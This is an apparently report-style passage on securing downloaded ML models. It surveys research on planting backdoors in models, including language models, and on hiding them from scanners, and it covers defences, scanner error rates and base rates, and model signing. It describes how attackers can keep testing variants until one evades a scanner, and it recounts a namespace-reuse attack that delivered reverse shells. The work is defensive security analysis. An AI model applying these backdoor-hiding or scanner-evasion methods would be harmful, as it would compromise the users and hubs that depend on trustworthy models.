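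Training on clean data afterwards can weaken an undetected backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned the Pythia model until the trigger worked almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A developer who does not know the trigger could not measure this decline and so would not know when to stop training.

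## Are there backdoors that no inspection can find?

For some kinds of model, cryptographers have designed backdoors that no practical test can detect, even one that examines every weight, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The proofs cover restricted or unusual networks, so they don't show that an ordinary backdoored language model can escape detection. They do rule out a scanner that separates clean models from backdoored ones in every case. A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it first.

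### Undetectability as a game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

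Whether the bank could discover the backdoor depends on the outcome of a game:

1. Someone tosses a coin. On heads, an honest trainer produces a model by an agreed procedure. On tails, the attacker produces one with a backdoor.
2. A tester who hasn't seen the coin examines the model.
3. The tester guesses whether the model has a backdoor.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. In symbols, every efficient test must satisfy

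|Pr(it flags an honest model) − Pr(it flags a backdoored model)| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" and "negligible" depend on a number n, which sets the length of the attacker's key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A gap is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n. The definition therefore describes what happens as keys get longer and gives no exact figure for a particular model.

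A scanner flags models with an undetectable backdoor at almost the same rate as honest models, so its false positive and false negative rates must add up to almost exactly 100%. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of honest models will miss about 99% of the backdoored ones.

The result also depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs, like a customer using a model over the internet. A white-box tester also sees the weights, as a hub's scanner does. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a white-box tester can run every black-box check and more, so a white-box undetectable backdoor is much better hidden than one that is only black-box undetectable.

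### A backdoor that needs a signature

The simplest secret key would be a password. The attacker could add a check to the model that makes it give the attacker's chosen answer whenever part of the input matches the password. Random testing would almost never find a 100-bit password, since there are about 10³⁰ possibilities. But anyone who examined the model could read the password and use it.

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature. The attacker has a secret key for signing messages and puts a matching public key in the model. The public key can check a signature but can't create one. The altered model treats every input as a message w, a desired answer y and a signature σ:

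- If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the model outputs y.
- Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original model.

An ordinary input contains no valid signature, so the backdoored model and the original behave identically unless someone has the secret key. A black-box tester who found any input on which they differed would have forged a signature, which even someone who has seen many signed inputs can't do. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on these functions. The method works on any model.

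A scanner that looks only at outputs, as BAIT does, would find nothing in a language model with such a check. A white-box tester might notice the check in the weights but still couldn't find an input that triggers it, so trigger inversion would fail too. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier design for transformers, the networks behind most language models, in which no efficient search can trigger the backdoor either, even with access to the weights. That design does not guarantee that an inspector won't notice the backdoor.

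### Backdoors hidden in random weights

To hide a backdoor from a white-box tester, Goldwasser and colleagues use models in which some of the weights are supposed to be random. One such method, random Fourier features, dates from 2007. It calculates

answer = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))]

Here x is the input, and the g and b values are random numbers that stay fixed. Training sets only the w values.

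The attacker draws the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Adding one secret list of numbers to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose the sum has two terms, −0.63 and 0.08. The total is −0.55, and the model rejects the loan. After the secret change, the terms are about 0.63 and −0.08, the total is about 0.55, and the model approves the loan.

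To detect this backdoor from the weights, a tester must distinguish ordinary random numbers from numbers with a repeating pattern in one secret direction, which is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Researchers have proved that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Any efficient detector for this backdoor, including one based on spectral signatures, would therefore also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe cannot be solved efficiently.

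The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the company ran the right procedure would not protect the bank unless the proof also covered the source of those numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights that use the ReLU function instead of the cosine. The proof assumes that it is computationally hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

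*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that these results apply only to networks with a single such layer, and only when the honest weights come from a known random distribution, which an attacker can imitate. In an ordinary language model, training adjusts the weights in every layer, so the honest weights follow no simple distribution.

The cosine backdoor is also less useful to an attacker than it appears. The secret change is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover it by subtraction and use the backdoor themselves. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious weakness, credited to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even more effectively than the planted one, so the backdoor,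 though hidden, gives the attacker no special power.

### A newer construction for deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage and works in networks with many layers. The first layer must have fixed random weights that compress the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel brightness values.

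The first layer multiplies a list of n input numbers, x, by a random table of weights, A, to produce a shorter list of m numbers. The attacker first picks a secret list z in which every entry is +1 or −1. The attacker then draws the rows of A at random, but in such a way that Az is almost zero. As a result,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The rest of the network receives almost the same numbers for x and x + z, so this backdoor, unlike the loan backdoor, makes the model produce almost the same output for two different inputs. An attacker might use it to get an altered picture past a system that compares pictures. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without z can efficiently find such a closely matching pair.

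Even unlimited computing power would help a tester only a little. A tester could try every possible z and find one that makes Az almost zero, but such a z also exists by chance for random tables without a backdoor, so finding one doesn't show that a table has a backdoor. The best possible test beats guessing by only a small margin, roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

That margin is small only when the first layer compresses the input heavily. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the method on 28 × 28 pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. The formula gives 0.57 for these values, so the theorem guarantees very little for a model of this size.

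In separate tests with n = 100 and m = 10, the attacker's planted z gave a result of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reached only 0.03. The theorem does not cover a backdoor this strong, because a tester with unlimited computing power could distinguish such a table from an honest one. The researchers think it is plausible that no efficient test could do so, but they have not proved it.

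The construction is still far from the models people usually download. Its later layers can't compress their input, so it does not cover an ordinary classifier that ends with ten categories. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, both from May 2026, target modern image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe both as more practical, but say neither offers the statistical guarantee of their own method.

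### Backdoors in obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, but only if the publisher obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its methods or training data.

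The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. An honest publisher converts the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. An attacker does the same but adds a secret check before obfuscating the circuit.

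The check uses a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short secret seed into a longer number that looks random. The attacker stores the longer number in the circuit. An input passes the check only if it contains a seed that produces that number, along with a valid signature. The argument that no test can notice the check has three steps:

1. Imagine replacing the stored number with a truly random one. No efficient test can detect the replacement, because the generator's output looks random.
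2. Almost no random number is a possible output of the generator. If seeds have 128 bits and outputs have 256, the chance is at most one in 2¹²⁸. After the replacement, therefore, almost certainly no input can pass the check, and the circuit behaves exactly like the original.
3. Obfuscation makes circuits with identical behaviour indistinguishable, so no efficient test can tell this circuit from the honest one. By the first step, no efficient test can tell the backdoored circuit from the honest one either.

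For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker can also hide a message in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt, a technique called steganography. The message satisfies the check, and the model then behaves like a different, malicious one.

They call their constructions "purely theoretical". Cryptographers have candidate methods for indistinguishability obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical. The proof also compares the backdoored model only with honest models obfuscated in the same way. The weights of an ordinary model on a hub don't resemble an obfuscated circuit, so a hub could reject obfuscated models without rejecting many honest ones.

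### Judging one input at a time

A defender who can't judge a whole model might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task with another game, for models that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model from an agreed class of models, and a source of ordinary inputs.
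2. Chance picks one input from that source to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different answer from the honest model on the trigger, but may differ on no more than a small share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must work out which.

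The defender can examine the whole model. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could also make the original and altered models swap roles, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

If the defender has unlimited time, its best chance of winning is about 1 − c × (VC dimension) × ε, where c is a constant, though it can always win half the time by guessing. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of yes and no answers.

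The defender's winning strategy is to learn what the model normally does. The defender collects ordinary inputs and the suspect model's answers to them, uses these examples to predict the answer for the input in question, and repeats this with fresh examples. The examples rarely include one where the backdoor changed the answer, so the predictions reflect normal behaviour. If most predictions differ from the suspect model's answer, the defender flags the input. Activation-matched fine-tuning uses a similar idea.

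Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. Each prediction then uses about 200,000 examples, and with enough votes, the defender provably has at least about a 98.5% chance of winning. But VC dimension grows with network size, so the same guarantee for a large model would require a much rarer trigger.

This strategy can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever someone can efficiently learn the class from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If inputs are random strings of bits, a rule that affects only one input in a billion can apply only after about 30 questions. The defender can follow an input through the tree and flag it if it passes through unusually many questions, without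 learning anything about the rest of the tree.

Efficient defence fails for the class of all circuits of moderate size, which includes almost anything a computer can calculate quickly. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit whose answers look random, then reverses its answer for the trigger and obfuscates it again. An efficient defender can't infer the correct answer for the trigger from the other answers, and the obfuscation hides the change. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing at random, even when given the trigger.

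Neither result transfers directly to a model hub. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the successful defences might not stop them. Defence fails for models whose answers look random, but nobody would download such a model, and defence might still work for useful ones.

### What the proofs mean for a scanner

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true if it means that no efficient scanner can work on every classifier. On the models with random cosine features, any such scanner's rates of missed backdoors and false alarms must add up to about 100%. A hub could refuse all models of that kind, but it would also reject those without backdoors.

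Some backdoors can be detected. These proofs don't cover backdoors planted by fine-tuning a language model on poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through data poisoning would usually fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because existing methods can sometimes detect them. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner found most of the simple backdoors in their creators' tests.

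The proofs also don't show that attackers use such methods. Researchers have yet to confirm even a simple backdoor in weights that an attacker spread through a hub. An attacker could evade today's scanners more easily without cryptography, for example by varying the backdoor's response. Today's scanners therefore fail mostly because of the limits of their particular methods, which better methods might overcome.

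No one yet knows how far scanners can improve. For a large language model with ordinary, unobfuscated weights, these papers prove neither that a backdoor can be white-box undetectable nor that a good enough scanner would always find one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user doesn't need to know whether a model has a backdoor if some routine treatment would make any backdoor harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can prepare for one such treatment, further training. The attacker can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and that ordinary training cannot change at all. A developer would notice if fine-tuning had no effect, but the attacker only needs to protect the part that checks signatures. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor already have this protection. Whether the backdoors in random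 weights can survive further training is an open question.

Another defense is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and average its answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same average, whatever the attacker did to the model. Averaging makes the model less accurate, though, unless the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. More noise protects against larger changes but reduces accuracy further. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes or still works despite the noise.

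*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using known structure in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first, rather than querying it on x, which an attacker may have altered. Each query looks random by itself, so the attacker cannot steer it towards the backdoor.

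If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the chance that either of the two answers is wrong is at most 2%. Doing the calculation three times and taking the majority result reduces the error rate to about 0.1%, but requires running the model six times. The user doesn't need access to the weights or need to know what the backdoor does.

The method works only if the correct answers have a suitable structure, which depends on the task and is outside the attacker's control. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2024 paper shows how to correct individual answers when the true function is close to linear or close to a polynomial, and how to produce a complete clean model when the function is dominated by a few strong repeating patterns. Some numerical prediction tasks meet these conditions. The answers people want from a language model have no known structure of this kind, since nobody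 can work out the right reply to one question by subtracting the reply to a random question from the reply to another.

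## How far can a verdict be trusted when malicious models are rare?

Most alarms on a model hub are likely to be false, even from a scanner with very low error rates, because harmless models outnumber malicious ones by thousands to one. For the same reason, a clean result is nearly always correct, but it may add little to what the user could have assumed without it. A second check makes alarms much more trustworthy if it makes different mistakes from the first. These calculations don't hold if an attacker keeps changing a file until the scanner passes it.

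### Why rarity makes alarms unreliable

Precision, the share of a scanner's alarms that are genuine, depends on three numbers: the share of all models that are malicious (p), the share of those that the scanner catches (d), and its false positive rate (f). Among N models, pN are malicious, and the scanner correctly flags pdN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it wrongly flags (1 − p)fN of those. Dividing the genuine alarms by all the alarms cancels N:

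precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Ali and Case confirmed 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploads to Hugging Face, or about 0.04%. Suppose a scanner catches all 41 and wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless models, the rate that Qin and colleagues measured for DITTO. It would raise about 735 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be genuine. If only the two uploads that Ali and Case class as real malware count as malicious, the share of genuine alarms falls to 0.3%.

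The 5% is a rough estimate because the 0.7% applies only to pickle files. If 9.3% of the uploads used pickle, as among popular repositories, and each of those had one pickle file, DITTO would raise only about 68 false alarms and its precision would be 38%. But the popular repositories that used pickle had about ten pickle files each, and any of them could cause a false alarm. If the uploads that used pickle also had ten each, precision would again be between 5% and 6%.

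A scanner's alarms are more often correct on a test collection than they would be on a hub, because a far larger share of the test files are malicious. A quarter of the PickleBall files were labeled malicious, and 83% of PickleScan's alarms on them were correct. At the same error rates, 0.6% of its alarms on the 105,000 uploads would be correct. AUROC does not reflect this drop, because it does not depend on how common malicious models are.

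Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, call this mistake the base rate fallacy. In their example, a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. With one attack for every 100 harmless cases, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. They surveyed researchers whose security papers they had reviewed, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the fallacy is common in the field. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends their list of pitfalls to anyone designing an experiment.

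### Precision on real uploads

Three searches of Hugging Face give precision directly, because people inspected every alarm.

| Search | Alarms | Genuine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four static scanners together, on 10,000 models | 565 | 8 | 1.4% |
| Hugging Face's "unsafe" label, on 8,859 popular files | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| The sandbox MOAT, on 77,974 files | 23 | 23 | 100% |

Malicious models were twice as common in the first sample as in the whole survey, yet precision was only 1.4%. Together, the four static scanners wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless models.

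MOAT's result shows that a scanner can have high precision even when malicious files are rare. If MOAT had a false positive rate of 0.7%, it would have raised about 550 false alarms on that many files, but it raised none.

### The same calculation for backdoors

Nobody knows how many models on hubs have backdoors, so any calculation needs an assumed rate. Suppose one in 10,000 does. Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of the simple backdoors in its main test, and suppose it wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among a million models, it would catch 88 of the 100 with backdoors and flag 9,999 clean ones, so only 0.9% of the flagged models would have backdoors. That share would be about 8% if backdoors were ten times as common and 0.09% if they were ten times rarer.

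An alarm would still raise the chance that a particular model has a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 115. A clean result would lower the chance to about one in 82,000, but only if real backdoors are as easy to detect as those in the test. Since 99.99% of the models are clean, a scanner that passed everything would be right 99.99% of the time.

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000. No published test of a backdoor scanner for language models is large enough to demonstrate a rate that low.

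### What a small test can show

Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms among 13 clean models, but that does not establish a false positive rate of zero, or even of 1%. If the true rate is r and the models are independent, the chance of no false alarms among n models is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

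A higher rate would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warns against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

| Test result | Highest true rate compatible with it |
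|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner: no false alarms among 13 clean models | 21% |
| DITTO: no misses among 92 malicious files | 3.2% |
| ModelShield: no false alarms among 252 harmless files | 1.2% |

For more than about 30 cases, 3/n is a good approximation, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. By this rule, a backdoor scanner would have to scan about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm to demonstrate a false positive rate below one in 11,000.

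Error rates are similarly uncertain when a scanner does make errors in testing. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 backdoored models, or 12%, but its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 24%. Even this range is too narrow, because the 41 models share one backdoor and 39 of them come from only five original models.

### When the attacker can run the scanner first

These bounds apply only if future uploads resemble the test files. The two can differ by accident, as Arp and colleagues showed with malware detectors for Android phones. One detector caught 96% of malicious apps when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. When both kinds came from Google's store, it caught 85%. In the first test, it had partly learned to recognise where an app came from, and it treated a web address for Google's store as one of the strongest signs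 that an app was harmless.

An attacker who tests files before publishing can deliberately raise the miss rate among uploaded files. Suppose DITTO's true miss rate were 3.2%, the highest rate compatible with its perfect score. An attacker who made 92 independent variants of a malicious file would have a 95% chance of getting at least one past it, by the same calculation that produced the bound. At 4.2 seconds per scan, testing all 92 would take less than seven minutes. The attacker would upload only a variant that passed, so the miss rate for that upload would be 100%.

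Real variants aren't independent. A scanner that recognises their shared method may catch every version, and the attacker would then need a new method. The difficulty of finding one matters more than the miss rate on old files, but a fixed test collection doesn't measure that difficulty.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives advice on testing defences against a related attack, in which someone alters an input to fool a model. It advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and then to try as hard as they can to defeat it themselves. The paper describes tests that use only existing attacks as "of very limited utility". Random testing is no substitute, because a system that fails once in a billion cases would pass a million random tests 99.9% of the time, while an attacker can search for the failure.

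They accept that a defence may depend on a secret, but only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by using the system. A hub's private detection rules would probably fail this test, since an attacker can upload files from a disposable account and read the results.

Designing attacks for a particular defence takes work. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers studied the source code of 13 defences and developed attacks on each. Researchers now use the same approach to test defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats tests with fixed attacks as only a baseline, because a capable attacker will adapt to the defence.

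*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker knows the defence's rules. The test measures how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the protected system can still do, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much the defence slows the system down. A similar test for model scanners could give skilled attackers a fixed amount of time and report how many malicious files they got past the scanner, alongside the false positive rate on ordinary uploads. The published error rates for file scanners come from fixed collections instead.

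### Adding a second check

A hub can reduce false alarms by running a scanner that needs little compute on every model, then a more thorough one on only the models flagged by the first. In the sample of 10,000, the static scanners flagged 565 models, eight of which were malicious, and ModelShield caught five of those eight. Its earlier test is compatible with a false-positive rate of at most 1.2%, which would mean at most about seven false alarms among the other 557. Precision would therefore rise from 1.4% to at least about 40%.

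At its average speed, ModelShield would need about 49 hours to test all 10,000 models on one machine and less than three hours to test only the flagged ones. The four static scanners together averaged 12.5 seconds per model, or about 35 hours for the whole sample, so running them first would save only a quarter of the time. The main benefit of chaining the tools is that people have far fewer alarms to examine.

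The disadvantage is that the chain misses every malicious model that either scanner misses. An attacker has to evade only one of them, and the first, which takes less compute, is usually easier to evade. The hub can limit this risk by also sending the second scanner a random sample of the models that the first one passed.

The benefit of a second scanner depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table uses the earlier example of a million models, 100 of them with backdoors, and a first scanner that catches 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

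| Second scanner | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Same error rates, independent mistakes | 77 | 100 | 44% |
| Catches 88%, but repeats half of the first scanner's false alarms | 77 | 5,000 | 1.5% |
| Same error rates, identical mistakes | 88 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The relevant false positive rate for the second scanner is therefore its rate on clean models that the first scanner has already flagged, not on all clean models. This rate may be much higher because the flagged models have something unusual about them.

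Existing file scanners share mistakes. ModelScan and PickleScan wrongly flagged the same 16 of the 252 harmless PickleBall files. If each had made 16 independent mistakes, they would have agreed on about one file. On the 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe", a user would have seen matching alarms from three scanners and might have concluded that the files were malicious, even though the tools had all made much the same mistake.

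A second check should use different evidence from the first. ModelShield and DITTO, for example, examine more than function names. Two backdoor scanners that both search for triggers might flag the same clean model because it has a natural shortcut. Similar scanners can also miss the same backdoors. BAIT and Microsoft's main test both look for a fixed response, so passing both is weak evidence against a backdoor whose response varies.

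### Deciding what to scan and review first

A hub that can't run a slow scan on every upload could start with popular models, where a missed attack would harm the most people. The 41 malicious models in the survey had 424 downloads in total when ModelShield detected them, and two models, one of them real malware, accounted for 300 of those. Scanning models once they reached 100 downloads would have included the most downloaded of these, but only after each had been downloaded about 100 times.

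A higher cut-off would miss more. None of the 41 had reached 1,000 downloads, the monthly minimum that Qin and colleagues used to define popular repositories. The hub could instead prioritize scanning models whose downloads are rising quickly or that claim to be versions of well-known ones. An attacker who inflated a model's download count to attract victims would then also get it scanned sooner.

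Low precision is easier to accept when an alarm only sends a model to a human reviewer. The 105,000 uploads in the survey arrived over six weeks, so 776 alarms would mean about 18 a day. At 15 minutes each, one person could review them in under five hours. The four static scanners' alarm rate would produce about 140 a day, or 35 hours of work. Reviewers who can't finish the list can start with the highest scores, or with models flagged by more than one kind of scanner.

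Review time also depends on what the scanner provides with the alarm. A reviewer can check an alarm quickly with DITTO's record of suspicious steps or a working trigger from a backdoor scanner. With only a suspicion score for a large language model, a reviewer might spend days on one alarm and still be unable to rule out a backdoor.

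## What can signatures and provenance records establish that a scan cannot?

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key published a model and that nobody has changed the files since, neither of which a scan can establish. But a publisher can sign a model they know is backdoored, or unknowingly sign one trained on poisoned data. Records of how a publisher made a model help people trace problems, though users have to take most of them on trust. Fully checking the training itself takes about as much computation as the original training, and still doesn't show that the data was clean.

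### What a clean result refers to

A scan result applies to particular files at the time of the scan. If the publisher uploads a new version an hour later, software that requests the model by name will usually download it, and it may not have a result yet. Results can also go out of date when the files stay the same, because scanners improve. PickleScan could properly scan the damaged files that ReversingLabs found in 2025 only after the company reported them. Anyone who keeps a model for months should rescan it periodically.

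Users change models too. They compress a model to fit a smaller computer, fine-tune it on their own data, or merge it with other models by combining the weights. Each of these steps produces weights that nobody has scanned. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor can stay inactive until someone merges the model with others. The paper recommends checking models before and after merging. Merging is common, with more than 160 merged models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

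The most important model to scan is therefore the one that will run. Scanning the original as well can help show whether a problem came from the publisher or a later step.

### Reused account names

A model's full name on Hugging Face combines the account and the model, as in Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that when someone deletes an account, anyone else can register its name. The new owner can upload a different model under the same full name, and any program that still requests that name will download it.

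Users may notice when a model is deleted, because it is unavailable until someone recreates it. They are less likely to notice a replacement after a company moves its models to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names and existing programs keep working. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect, and programs load it without any interruption that might alert users.

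Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that run models from Hugging Face for customers. Both still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded under the old name a model containing a reverse shell.

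Both attacks gave the researchers access to the environment where the model ran. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, it could have let an attacker into the customer's other cloud systems. They removed the payloads afterwards.

Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models by names anyone could register. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and the company has since checked daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocked their deployment on Vertex AI. When they published their findings that September, they considered the wider problem unsolved.

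### Pinning a version

A user can avoid unexpected replacements by pinning the model, which means requesting an exact version instead of the latest one. A hash of the repository's contents and history identifies each version. A stranger who takes over the repository's name cannot in practice create different files with the same hash, so a pinned request would fail instead of fetching the stranger's model.

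Pinning controls only which version the user requests. The user should also record a hash of each downloaded file with the scan result. If the hashes match when the model runs, the files are the ones the scanner examined. For sensitive uses, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a scanned copy in the organisation's own storage, where changes on the hub can't affect it. They also suggest searching the organisation's code for model names, which can turn up in default settings and comments.

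A pinned model doesn't receive corrections automatically, so someone has to review and scan each update. Pinning also can't protect against a file that fetches something from outside, as the script in the fake Privacy Filter repository did.

### How model signing works

A hash shows that two copies are the same, but not who made the first one. Model signing adds the publisher's identity. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the process:

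1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model package, including the configuration and tokenizer.
2. It puts the hashes into a list with a standard layout, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. After the download, the user's software checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the signer is the one the user expected.
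5. It recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

If an attacker changes one word in a model's prompt template after the publisher has signed the package, the file's hash changes and the comparison in step 5 fails. If the attacker also updates the hash in the manifest to match, step 4 fails, because signing the new manifest requires the publisher's private key. A signature can therefore expose an altered template, which a sandbox would probably miss.

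Signing a single list of file hashes is safer than signing each file separately, because with separate signatures an attacker could combine an old configuration file with new weights, both validly signed. Keeping a separate hash for each file also saves time, because a computer can calculate many hashes at once and a user who needs only the safetensors copy of the weights doesn't have to check the pickle copy.

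CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter it before publication, and to sign again when they publish it. Users should verify the signature right after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it. A hub can also check signatures and reject packages that contain files not listed in the manifest. Users still need to check for themselves, because an attacker who controlled the hub could make it display any result.

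The user also has to know whose signature to look for. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a method that ties each signature to an online identity. To verify a model, the user enters the signer's expected identity and the service that confirms it. Publishers can also sign with a company certificate or a bare key. A bare key has no identity attached, so the user must find out from another source who owns it.

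### Who signs models

In April, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library it had developed with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a standard format for the signatures, so that tools from different companies can check them.

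NVIDIA has used the format for all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's examples of hubs that have integrated signing include NGC and Google's Kaggle, but not Hugging Face, where researchers found all the confirmed malicious packages. A user who accepted only signed models would probably have to reject most of those on Hugging Face.

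### What a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model. This is true only if users refuse unsigned models and know which signer to expect. Otherwise, an attacker could delete the signature or replace it with their own. An attacker who controlled the hub could also offer an old version that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature.

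The table compares two checks. The first uses hashes the user recorded from an earlier download, and the second uses the original publisher's signature.

| What happened | Recorded hashes | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters a file on the hub | do not match | invalid |
| A stranger takes over the account name and uploads another model | do not match | missing, or from someone else |
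| The publisher signs and uploads a malicious update | do not match | valid |
| A thief signs an altered model with the publisher's key | do not match | valid |
| The original model already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it | match | valid |
| Someone compresses or fine-tunes the model | do not match | does not cover the new weights |

Hashes catch more of these changes, but they also flag every harmless update, and they can't help with a first download. Signatures can help there, and anyone who had insisted on OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake Privacy Filter without a scanner. But many legitimate uploads are other people's versions of well-known models, and these can't have the original publisher's signature either.

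Signing also makes dishonesty riskier for the publisher, who can't easily deny having released a signed model. If users find a backdoor in it, they can stop trusting everything from that signer. Losing that trust matters more to a company with a reputation than to an attacker with a new account.

### Records of how a model was made

OpenSSF points out that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches the one its developers meant to train. A publisher can address this by signing statements about how they made the model or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has changed it, but not that the statement is true.

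A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, the datasets and the software libraries, ideally with a hash for each. Two common formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe models and datasets. The list is most useful after someone finds a problem. For example, if a dataset turns out to be poisoned, an organisation can search its lists for models trained on it. But a publisher can leave a dataset off the list, and users usually can't detect the omission by examining the weights.

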